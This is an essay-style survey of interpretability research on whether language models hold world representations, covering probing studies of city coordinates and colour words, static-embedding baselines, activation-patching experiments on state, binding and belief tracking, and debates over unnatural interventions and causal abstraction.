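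Selectivity can be a misleading measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts information by prompting a model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would therefore rank it last among the probes compared, but another test in the same paper ranked it as the one that learned least by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot encode a random labelling. Each word always has the same random tag, so if a probe can identify the word from the activations, they also contain what it needs to look up the tag.

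For geography, the equivalent control is to shuffle the coordinates among the cities. This can show that a probe's success depends on the real pairing of names with places. But shuffling breaks that pairing whether the model has a map of the world or only a record of which words tend to appear near "Lisbon", so the control cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed several language models and Word2Vec for the coordinates of 3,527 cities, also using the shuffled control. Word2Vec produces *static word embeddings*, in which each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it, and it does not process context. With a probe that had a hidden layer, the error was 67% lower than with shuffled coordinates for Word2Vec, 59% lower for the larger of two BERT models and 42% lower for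 GPT-2. With a linear probe, the larger BERT did better than Word2Vec, with reductions of 56% and 50%. None of the predictions was precise, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 km.

Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this study's modest results to the size of its models, the largest of which was about 200 times smaller than Llama-2-70B. The difference in size explains why their own scores were higher, but they did not test how well static embeddings would do on their data.

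### Geography from word co-occurrence

Researchers can recover a geographical layout from text by counting words. Louwerse and Zwaan published evidence of this for real cities in 2009. In 2012, Louwerse and Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, so the method evidently also works for fictional places. Liétard and colleagues give an example of how such information gets into text. People often mention Copenhagen and Malmö together because a bridge connects them, even though they are in different countries.

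Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical account of why a linear probe can then read coordinates or dates. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur close together. Their main assumption is that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between i and j)

for some function C. With months, for example, how much more often "April" and "May" occur together than chance would predict depends only on the fact that they are one month apart, and is the same for "October" and "November". They checked this against real text and found that it describes the data well.

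Models such as Word2Vec learn a good approximation of the strongest patterns in the table of these co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues prove that these patterns are waves when the assumption holds and the words lie evenly spaced along a line or around a circle. One component of the vectors rises and falls once over the whole range, the next does so faster, and so on. For the months, the slowest pair of waves traces a circle. For years, a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover the date, and each faster wave makes the estimate more precise. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

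They then deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle remained. "April" still occurs near words for spring weather and "October" near words for autumn, so the time of year affects which words occur together across much of the vocabulary. Co-occurrence statistics describe text, but they also reflect the world, because the seasons and the distances between places affect what people write. A state that varies with location because of these statistics therefore still tracks location. It remains disputed whether a language model has anything more like a map than a set of word vectors has.

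### The static-embedding baseline

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the missing comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and historical figures. Barenholtz kept their training and test split and their type of probe, but replaced each activation with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name. R² for the coordinates was about 0.50 with GloVe, a set of static embeddings trained on six billion tokens, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B, which was trained on two trillion.

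Some of the words behind the GloVe score are easy to interpret. The vectors for places further east tend to lie closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for places further west tend to lie closer to the names of American universities. Places further south tend to lie closer to "dengue" and "Mozambican". The similarity between a place name and a single word correlates with the place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

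The gap between 0.50 and 0.88 may not measure a map that only the language model has, because R² can be high even when the predictions don't distinguish between places in the same country. For example, if two towns in Norway are at latitudes 60 and 62, and two in Kenya are at −1 and 1, someone who answers 61 for both Norwegian towns and 0 for both Kenyan ones scores an R² of 0.999 without being able to say which Norwegian town is further north.

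The real list is similar, because 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% of the variation in longitude lies between countries. Barenholtz built a predictor that receives each place's true country and always answers with the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. It scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.91 for Llama-2-70B. A perfect map would score 1.00, so only the last 0.03 or 0.04 of the scale separates it from a list of countries with their average positions, and no Llama-2 model scores in that range. The comparison favours the predictor, since a model has to infer the country from the place's name. But it shows that a score of 0.88 is compatible with knowing most places' countries and nothing more precise about their locations.

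Barenholtz next measured how well the predictions order places within a country, by subtracting each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlating what was left. The correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe. Llama-2 is clearly better, but its order within countries is still weak. Replacing each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all order within countries, raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

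The activations contain more information about positions within countries than these correlations suggest. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by getting the country right, and may neglect the rest. Barenholtz therefore removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from country labels, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static vectors could still predict lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this finer order isn't in the GloVe vectors, at least not in a form that a linear map can find. This is the paper's best evidence that Llama-2 contains something beyond coarse sorting. Removing what the country labels predict also cut the overall R² to 0.01 or less, but this doesn't show that the model contains only countries, because even a perfect map would fall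 to about 0.04 without the 96% of its variation that lies between countries.

Most test places have neighbours from the same country in the probe's training data, which helps the probe locate them. To remove this help, Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each continent in turn. Every set of vectors, from GloVe to Llama-2, did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and with the Americas left out, half of its longitude estimates were off by more than 152 degrees.

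Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had done better when a country was left out, but a missing country still has neighbours in the probe's training data. Leaving out a continent severely tests the probe as well as the model. If the model's coordinates bend or stretch between one part of the world and another, a linear probe fitted to Africa, Asia, Europe and Oceania will misplace Chicago even if the model has a good map. The failure therefore removes a reason to believe in a global map with straight axes, but other kinds of map remain possible.

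An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two places called Georgia, and it treats "Trump International Hotel" as three unrelated words. For the last comparison, Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to that article and from the articles linked with it. Like the word vectors, these do not change with context, but each place has its own. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector.

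| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
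| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Knowing which place a name refers to raises the R² of the static vectors from 0.61 and 0.66 to 0.79, the same as that of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights. But Pythia's typical error, shown in the last column, is half that of the static vectors, so Pythia must also make some very large mistakes to have the same R². Llama-2, with an R² of 0.89, places half of the names within about 760 km of their true locations, about a third of the 2,450 km for the static vectors.

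For the historical figures, GloVe scores about 0.50 on the year of death and Llama-2-7B scores 0.78. Almost all the variation lies between centuries, and every set of vectors orders people poorly within a century. Static vectors for individual people score 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same names. But on dates, at least, Llama-2 generalises a little and GloVe does not, since Llama-2 still scored 0.19 when Barenholtz left out whole periods, while GloVe fell to −0.11.

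Barenholtz's comparison undermines the inference from a high R² on new names to a representation of the world that goes beyond word associations. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack a map, and the comparison doesn't bear on experiments that alter activations. The vectors for individual places have two advantages: each is already tied to a known place, and they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test data. They show that word associations can support most of the score once the place is known, but not that Llama-2 gets its score that way. The comparison also stops at 7 billion weights, and a larger model might do better within countries or across continents. Averaging a name's vectors as they enter Llama-2, before any layer has processed them, gives an R² of only 0.53 and 0.60, so the layers clearly add something, though R² alone can't be used to tell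 what they add.

### Colour words

Colour is a harder test than geography in one respect, because writers often mention that Lyon is in France but rarely describe how similar violet looks to maroon. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. The data came from 51 English speakers who had each named 330 coloured chips.

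In the first of two tests, they took the 18 most common colour words and computed, for every pair, how similar the words' vectors are and how similar the colours are. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every comparison, 0 when they agree on half, and −1 when they agree on none. BERT, reading the words in simple sentences about objects, reached 0.24 in its best layer. This is significantly above zero, and shuffling the colours made the correlation disappear. But the effect is small, since the rankings agree on only about 62% of comparisons. FastText, a set of static embeddings, reached 0.23 with one vector per word, whereas BERT's 0.24 was the best result from many layers. The average across BERT's layers was 0.19.

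The second test used a linear map from word vectors to the colours of the chips, with a control task that shuffled the colours among the chips at random. Selectivity, here the difference in explained variance between the two tasks, was 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, another language model, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for fastText and simple co-occurrence counts. Part of each score probably comes from how people named the chips, because Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by a weighted average of the vectors for the words people had used for it. People describe two neighbouring shades with nearly the same mixture of "green" and "turquoise", so the shades get nearly the same average whatever the vectors for those words are. Even with an arbitrary vector for each word, a probe should recover much of the colour chart. Shuffling the colours removes this advantage from the control task,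 so selectivity still includes it. The small difference between the models and the baselines is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

Abdou and colleagues also examined why some colour words match the colour space better than others. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, while words that modify a wide variety of nouns matched better. This would be expected if the information comes from people describing the colours of things.

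Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested GPT-3's behaviour instead of its activations. They gave the model, which has 175 billion weights, 63 examples of a colour's name with its RGB code, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to show. Most of the examples came from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. They then asked the model to name colours from other regions, such as navy blue. GPT-3 could have memorised RGB codes from the many tables on the web, so they repeated the test after rotating the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the relations among colours the same. In a third version they assigned the codes at random.

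GPT-3's first answer was right 23% of the time with the true codes, 21% with the rotated ones and 11% with the random ones. Four smaller models did no better than 11% with the true codes. Lenient scoring, which counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", probably accounts for much of the 11% with random codes. The small drop from 23% to 21% is good evidence against a memorised table. GPT-3 seems to have used relations among colour words that it had learned from text to name colours in an unfamiliar colour space, though it succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Unlike decoding, a result of this kind can show that the model uses the structure when it answers, but it cannot show where in the model the structure is.

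### Later models

The largest model in the static-embedding comparison dates from 2023, and later work extends the decoding results to newer systems, but mostly without that baseline. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied commercial models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained no probe. For time, they took a few pairs of early and late texts, summed the vector differences within each pair to get a direction, and ranked all the other texts by how closely their vectors point along it. With three pairs of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the ranking from one model, voyage-lite-01, agreed with the true order at a Kendall's τ of 0.79, while OpenAI's ada-002 reached 0.59. For a list of well-known sites around the world, a Google model reached 0.62 for latitude and 0.80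 for longitude. It badly misplaced the Statue of Liberty, perhaps because many replicas exist or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

In news articles from 2020 to 2025, the method could order days between its examples, but not days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues infer that the direction reflects how topics drifted during those years rather than a general axis of time. Static embeddings would also pick up drifting topics, so the experiment does not show whether the newer models contain anything more. In preliminary tests, some signal remained after the researchers masked years, events and people's names.

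*GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 models to name the place at given coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time and the right city 23.0% of the time, while GPT-5.1 scored 81.1% and 12.9%. Adding small random errors to the coordinates changed the results little, and *GPSBench* takes this as a sign that the models had not just memorised strings of digits. The gap between countries and cities resembles the one Barenholtz found inside Llama-2, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a city is a much smaller target and because the models had to go from coordinates to names. A model might find that hard even if its activations for "Lyon" contained an accurate position.

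A November 2026 experiment more directly separates remembering particular places from having a general map. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues used Airbnb listings to train GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, recent models with public weights, to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. They then tested the models on locations from the training data and on whole areas left out of it. Models given coordinates as ordinary text were best at recalling descriptions they had seen, while models given each location as a vector, designed so that nearby places have similar vectors, did better in the areas they had not seen.

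Probes and clustering also suggested that these models' activations followed the layout of the city more closely. But the researchers had built part of that layout into the input, so the result is weak evidence about what text alone would produce. It does show that a model can recall facts about places well without being able to infer the facts it wasn't given, so success on places in the training data is poor evidence that a model has an internal map.

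### What decoding alone can establish

The decoding studies leave little doubt that activations in ordinary language models carry information about where places are and when people lived, which meets the information condition for representation. This condition is weak, because the static vectors also meet it, though less precisely, and they are just a table of numbers that does nothing until someone looks it up. Anyone who thinks decoding is enough for representation has to accept that the table represents the world. Structural matches of this kind also arise easily, which is a reason to require more than decoding.

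Decoding also leaves open which feature a state tracks. Country and latitude vary together so closely that a probe trained to predict one will succeed on a state that tracks only the other, and probes for whether a sentence is true face a similar problem. Higher accuracy on the same examples would not help much. Barenholtz proposes testing cases in which the facts differ from what the surrounding words would suggest. For example, much of what people write about the Falkland Islands concerns Britain, but the islands lie in the South Atlantic. If a probe trained on other places put them near Scotland, it would be picking up their association with Britain, and if it put them near Patagonia, a map inside the model would be the better explanation.

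Even that test would not show whether the use condition is met, because Llama-2 might compute a good estimate of a town's latitude and then not use it when asked which of two towns is further north.

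## Changing internal states in models trained on ordinary text

A researcher could test whether Llama-2 uses its estimate of a town's latitude by changing the estimate and checking whether the model's answers change. Suppose the model correctly answers that Oslo is further north than Rome. If it got this answer by comparing latitudes in its activations, changing its estimate of Oslo's latitude to 30 degrees should make it answer "Rome". Its answer to a question about Norway's currency should stay the same.

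A changed answer is weak evidence by itself, because almost any large disturbance affects what a model writes. Researchers therefore compare the edit with a control, such as a random change of the same size, which should not have the predicted effect. They also need to check that the edit did not just supply the answer. In many experiments, they run the model on two texts and copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the answer to the second text is "tea", and the model then answers "tea" to the first, the copied activation may have contained only the word "tea" and nothing about the situation. The best experiments predict an answer that the model would not give to either text.

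### Emptying a beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, two models trained on ordinary text such as news and web pages. They trained the models further on two simple kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix the coloured liquids. TextWorld texts are transcripts of an adventure game in which a player opens doors and picks things up. Both often omit the consequences of actions. For example, if a player takes a key from a chest that held nothing else, the chest is now empty, even if this isn't written.

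A linear probe on T5's activations got every property right for 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy and 96.9% of the objects in TextWorld. The best simple guess without a language model was right for 62.7% and 81.8%, assuming either that nothing had changed or that everything was in its most common state. Most of the probe's advantage comes from pre-training, since a probe on a T5 without the further training still scored 74.1% and 94.3%. The probe recovered complete situations much less often, 14.3% of the time in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld.

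BART and T5 process the whole text before they write anything, so later instructions can affect the activations at the words that first describe a beaker. Li, Nye and Andreas used this in their intervention. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents, the first of which goes on to empty beaker 1 and the second beaker 2. They then replaced the first text's activations at the description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. The description has the same wording in both texts, so the swap transfers only what the model computed from the rest of the second text. Neither text leaves both beakers empty, but if the model uses these states, its next instruction should be consistent with both being empty and so should not pour from, drain or mix either one.

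| Activations the model continues from | BART: next instruction fits two empty beakers | T5: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text that empties beaker 1 | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Text that empties beaker 2 | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Spliced from both | 57.7% | 75.4% |

With unedited activations, the models' outputs were consistent 87% to 96% of the time with the one beaker that the text had emptied, so the splice worked well but not perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this tentative evidence that the model represents the state of things a text describes. It adds that the same edit failed on a similar network with random weights, so the editing procedure alone does not produce the effect.

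In *Language Models as World Models*, a talk on this work, Andreas (2024) considered a more modest description of what the probe reads. Perhaps the model stores with each object whatever the text has said about it, and the probe checks whether a particular piece of information is there. Andreas thought this was probably true, provided that the stored information includes what the text implies. For example, "drain 2 from the second beaker" doesn't say that the beaker is now empty, which follows only if it held two units to begin with.

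Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how models compute such updates by training them to give the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two methods. In the first, they combine neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, then combine those, and so on, which takes far fewer rounds than following the swaps one at a time. In the second, they first work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out some of the possible orders, and then combine swaps as in the first method. Models that learned the first method tended to generalise better.

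### Who lives where

A model that reads about several people must also keep track of which facts belong to whom. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. The pairing of Bob with Thailand appears only in the passage, so the model must hold it in its activations rather than recall it from its weights.

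Their hypothesis is that the model adds a matching mark to each name and its country:

activation at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b₁, activation at "France" = g(France) + c₁

activation at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b₂, activation at "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + c₂

Here f and g give a vector for the name or country itself, and b and c are the marks, which depend only on whether the pair comes first or second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose mark matches Bob's.

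Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They added this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand". This swaps the marks without changing the countries, so the model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the marks on the names should have the same effect, and swapping them on both the names and the countries should restore the original answers. The table gives the share of answers from a 30-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA that were correct according to the original passage. As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors of the same length.

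| Marks exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.00 means that the model switched to the other person's city every time. Scores near zero show that the edit did more than confuse the model. The measure considers only the two answers that the passage supports, so a confused model would still be right about half the time.

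The marks also carry over between tasks. On passages with three people, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with marks from the original task, 80% with marks from a task about fruit, and 71% with marks from passages about coloured shapes. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, though models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task. Later work also suggests that the explanation is incomplete. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) notes that earlier accounts of how models use position to pair things up were either tested only in narrow settings or predicted the effects of interventions poorly.

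### What a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, extended this kind of analysis to beliefs. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character neither filled it nor saw it filled. Most models they tried could not do this reliably. Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained Meta model, which was right 95% of the time when neither character could see the other and 92% when the story specified who could see whom.

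They propose that the model first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, then copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model also copies their marks to the end of the question. An attention step matches these copies with the ones at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's own mark, "second". A later step uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee".

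To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues replaced the activation at the colon just before the answer with the one from another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. When they replaced it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as it would if the activation already contained the answer. When they replaced it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The hypothesis predicts this, because at these layers the activation should carry only the mark "first", and the first drink in the original story is beer. It is hard to see how copying over just an answer could have this effect.

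In another experiment, the researchers took a story in which one character cannot observe the other and replaced the activations at the sentences about who sees whom with activations from a story in which that character can. Doing this at layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had already answered correctly, so the results concern how it succeeds, not how often. The stories are simpler than the word "belief" may suggest, because their characters either know what a container holds or know nothing about it, and none of them is mistaken. The researchers also report finding the mechanism in BigToM, an existing dataset of stories about belief.

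### From Dallas to Austin

In the studies so far, researchers changed facts that the text supplied. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a fact that the text left out. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

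The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model with 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features active on this prompt affect one another and grouped those with related meanings. They then tested the groups by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the "Texas" features largely unchanged, and the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

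In the most specific test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found by using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A direct link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take the two steps, but that a shortcut operates alongside them.

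They present the case as an existence proof and give no overall success rate. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. But they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the interpretation to fit the results.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the programmer Willison describes this work as a follow-up to the research behind "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that Anthropic made public in 2024. Anthropic had found a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic held the feature at a very high level, the model brought the bridge into conversations about other things and sometimes described itself as the bridge.

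This demonstration tests less than the Texas experiment, which tested whether the model would give one particular answer that depended on combining California with the request for a capital. The demonstration shows that the feature affects what the model writes about, but a feature that only made words associated with the bridge more likely could have much the same effect. It also doesn't show whether the model has accurate information about the bridge, or whether the feature refers to it.

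### Described situations and the actual world

A language model computes the same activations from the same words, whether they come from a novel or a news report. If a passage about Alice in Paris is true, a state that tracks the passage also carries information about a real person, but only because the writer got it right. The state would be the same if the writer had invented the passage and Alice did not exist. A state can therefore track the situation a text describes without tracking the actual world.

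The beaker, binding and belief studies all concern described situations. The beakers and people are fictional, which does not weaken the results because the hypothesis was about what follows from the text. Othello-GPT's board belongs in the same group, since the model was trained on random games that nobody had played. The Dallas experiment and the decoding of city coordinates concern facts that the prompt leaves out, so they bear on what a model has learned about the actual world. The binding task requires both kinds of information. Only the passage states that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, but the model must already have learned that the capital is Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt changed only the information that came from the passage.

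Li, Nye and Andreas use "meaning" in a deliberately narrow sense, in which following a described situation is enough. They take this sense from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats a sentence's meaning as its effect on an *information state*, the set of situations compatible with everything said so far. "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out every situation in which the chest also holds an apple. None of the remaining situations has to be real. Li, Nye and Andreas present their findings as an empirical response to Bender and Koller, and the findings count against the view that such models learn only which words go together. But the findings do not connect the word "key" to any real key, and Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that the coconut catapult in Bender and Koller's example belongs to a much richer world than a row of beakers.

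A learned fact isn't necessarily about the actual world either. A model trained on enough fantasy novels could pass the same kind of two-step test about an invented kingdom and its capital. The Texas case differs in where the training text came from, since most people who write that Austin is the capital of Texas do so because it is. The intervention shows that the model uses an intermediate state for Texas, but it provides no evidence about where the training text came from.

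To test this distinction, researchers could give a model a story in which Dallas is part of California, then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, once in the story and once in reality. If the model's "Texas" features follow the story whichever question it receives, they track the description. If the model answers both questions correctly, and researchers can change one answer without changing the other, it has separate states for the story and for reality. Separate states are plausible because the models in the work on belief already distinguish what the story says from what a character knows.

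The studies also differ in how directly they bear on whether text prediction alone can produce a state that a model uses. LLaMA had no post-training, and the extra training for BART and T5 consisted of more text to predict, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku had both been post-trained. Among these experiments, the clearest evidence that prediction alone is enough therefore comes from those on situations described in text.

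### Unnatural states and hidden pathways

An edit can put a model into a state that it would never reach by reading text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the activations that a model naturally computes for some concept all lie in a disc of radius r around a point c. Two of them, on the edge of the disc, are

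c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r)

If a researcher copies only the first coordinate of the first activation into the second, the result is

c + (r, r), at a distance of √(r² + r²) = r√2 from c

This is about 41% further from the centre than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models, including a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's averaged differences. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied a feature's strength by as much as 15 in some experiments.

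They do not conclude that the results are wrong. Some departures from natural activations make no difference to the computation. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a table of weights W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the step gives the same result as before. Other departures can activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that plays no role on natural text but happens to produce the predicted answer. The intervention would then succeed for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

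The spliced beakers, like the unreachable Othello boards, are a strong test because the model has never encountered such combinations. For the same reason, researchers can be less sure that the model processes them in the usual way.

Researchers disagree about how common hidden pathways are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) recount that Makelov and colleagues built a concrete example, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases arise in practice. Researchers normally can't check because they don't know which pathway made an intervention succeed. Liu and Chen solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about seven billion weights. The planted pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers can switch them off. If an intervention produces the predicted answer only while the planted pathways are switched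 on, it has succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

The tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The most vulnerable method was distributed alignment search, in which an algorithm looks for a direction in the activations along which swaps give the predicted output. The algorithm can settle on any direction that gives this output, including one that acts through a hidden pathway. For most kinds of planted pathway, when the pathway was present during the search, it supplied more than half of the effect in 81% to 100% of the method's successes on the pronoun task. Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did not guard against this problem. On the pronoun task, the edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural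 activations than the genuine successes did.

The results were much better in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on parts of the network working outside their usual range. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real information, the search still found edits that worked, and about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on such unusual activity. These rates could be too low, because the check is unreliable when every unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural.

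The studies of described situations are partly protected against this problem. Feng and Steinhardt averaged activations rather than searching for vectors that would produce the right answer. Prakash and colleagues did search to narrow down where the marks are, but they got the same "beer" and "tea" answers when they copied the whole activation, which the model had computed for itself on another story. To explain the binding results, a hidden pathway would also have to switch the answers when the researchers exchanged either set of marks and restore them when they exchanged both.

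### Matching any network to any algorithm

Most of these experiments compare a model with a simple algorithm, such as "find the matching mark, then fetch the word". Researchers assign each variable in the algorithm to some part of the activations, change that part, and check whether the model's output changes as the algorithm's would if they changed the variable. When it always does, they call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network. To make the assignment, they use an *alignment map*, which converts the activations into a form where the variables are separate.

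Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every input produces distinct activations at each layer, and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from its activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and set the activation to one that gives the required output. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the match is not evidence of how the network works.

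Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not perform the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights on new sentences of the same kind. It also matched trained models too small to have learned the task, though less accurately.

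One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest of these models, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task, as expected if the maps detect something the model has learned. But this restriction assumes that models encode information linearly, which Sutter and colleagues regard as unproven. They call the choice of maps a dilemma, since simple maps may miss information and complicated ones can find a match anywhere. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason to think the assumption has caused few problems so far, because researchers know of no variable that a pre-trained large language model uses in a non-linear form. However, small networks trained on artificial tasks do use such variables, and researchers who look mainly with linear tools are less likely to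 find others.

Another reply is that the map might not generalise. Sutter and colleagues note that the map in their proof needs perfect information about the network and the inputs. They add that researchers might not be able to learn it from limited data, and that it might not work on new inputs. Their experiments weaken this reply, since the learned maps did work on new sentences. A harder test would use sentences of a different kind, as Feng and Steinhardt did when they transferred marks from one task to another.

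The result does not undermine the experiments on beakers, binding and belief, because their edits only copy activations or add and subtract vectors. Operations this simple are unlikely to perform the computation that the researchers attribute to the model, and the beaker edit failed on a model with random weights, which supports this. But an experiment can show that a model uses a state without explaining the model's mistakes. Li, Nye and Andreas leave open whether a model that tells someone to pour from an empty beaker has the wrong state for that beaker or has the right one and fails to use it.

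## Errors, truth and the possibility of misrepresentation

If a model outputs an instruction to pour from an empty beaker because its internal state represents the beaker as containing liquid, that state misrepresents the beaker. But to call the state wrong, we have to know what it should represent, and the state's causes and effects do not determine what it should represent.

### Flies and bees

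Millière and Buckner explain the difficulty with a frog. A state in the frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If a state is about whatever reliably causes it, this one is about flies or bees and is correct both times, even though it seems natural to say that the frog mistook the bee for a fly. Any further cause would be added to the list, so the state could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the state's content becomes a string of causes joined by "or".

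Looking for the most reliable connection doesn't help. Suppose flies account for 95% of the times the state occurs and bees for the rest. Then

P(fly | state) = 0.95 and P(fly or bee | state) = 1

If a state represented whatever it indicates most reliably, a state in a frog that responds to both flies and bees would represent "fly or bee" rather than "fly". The frog's behaviour doesn't settle which of the two it represents either, because the frog snaps at both insects.

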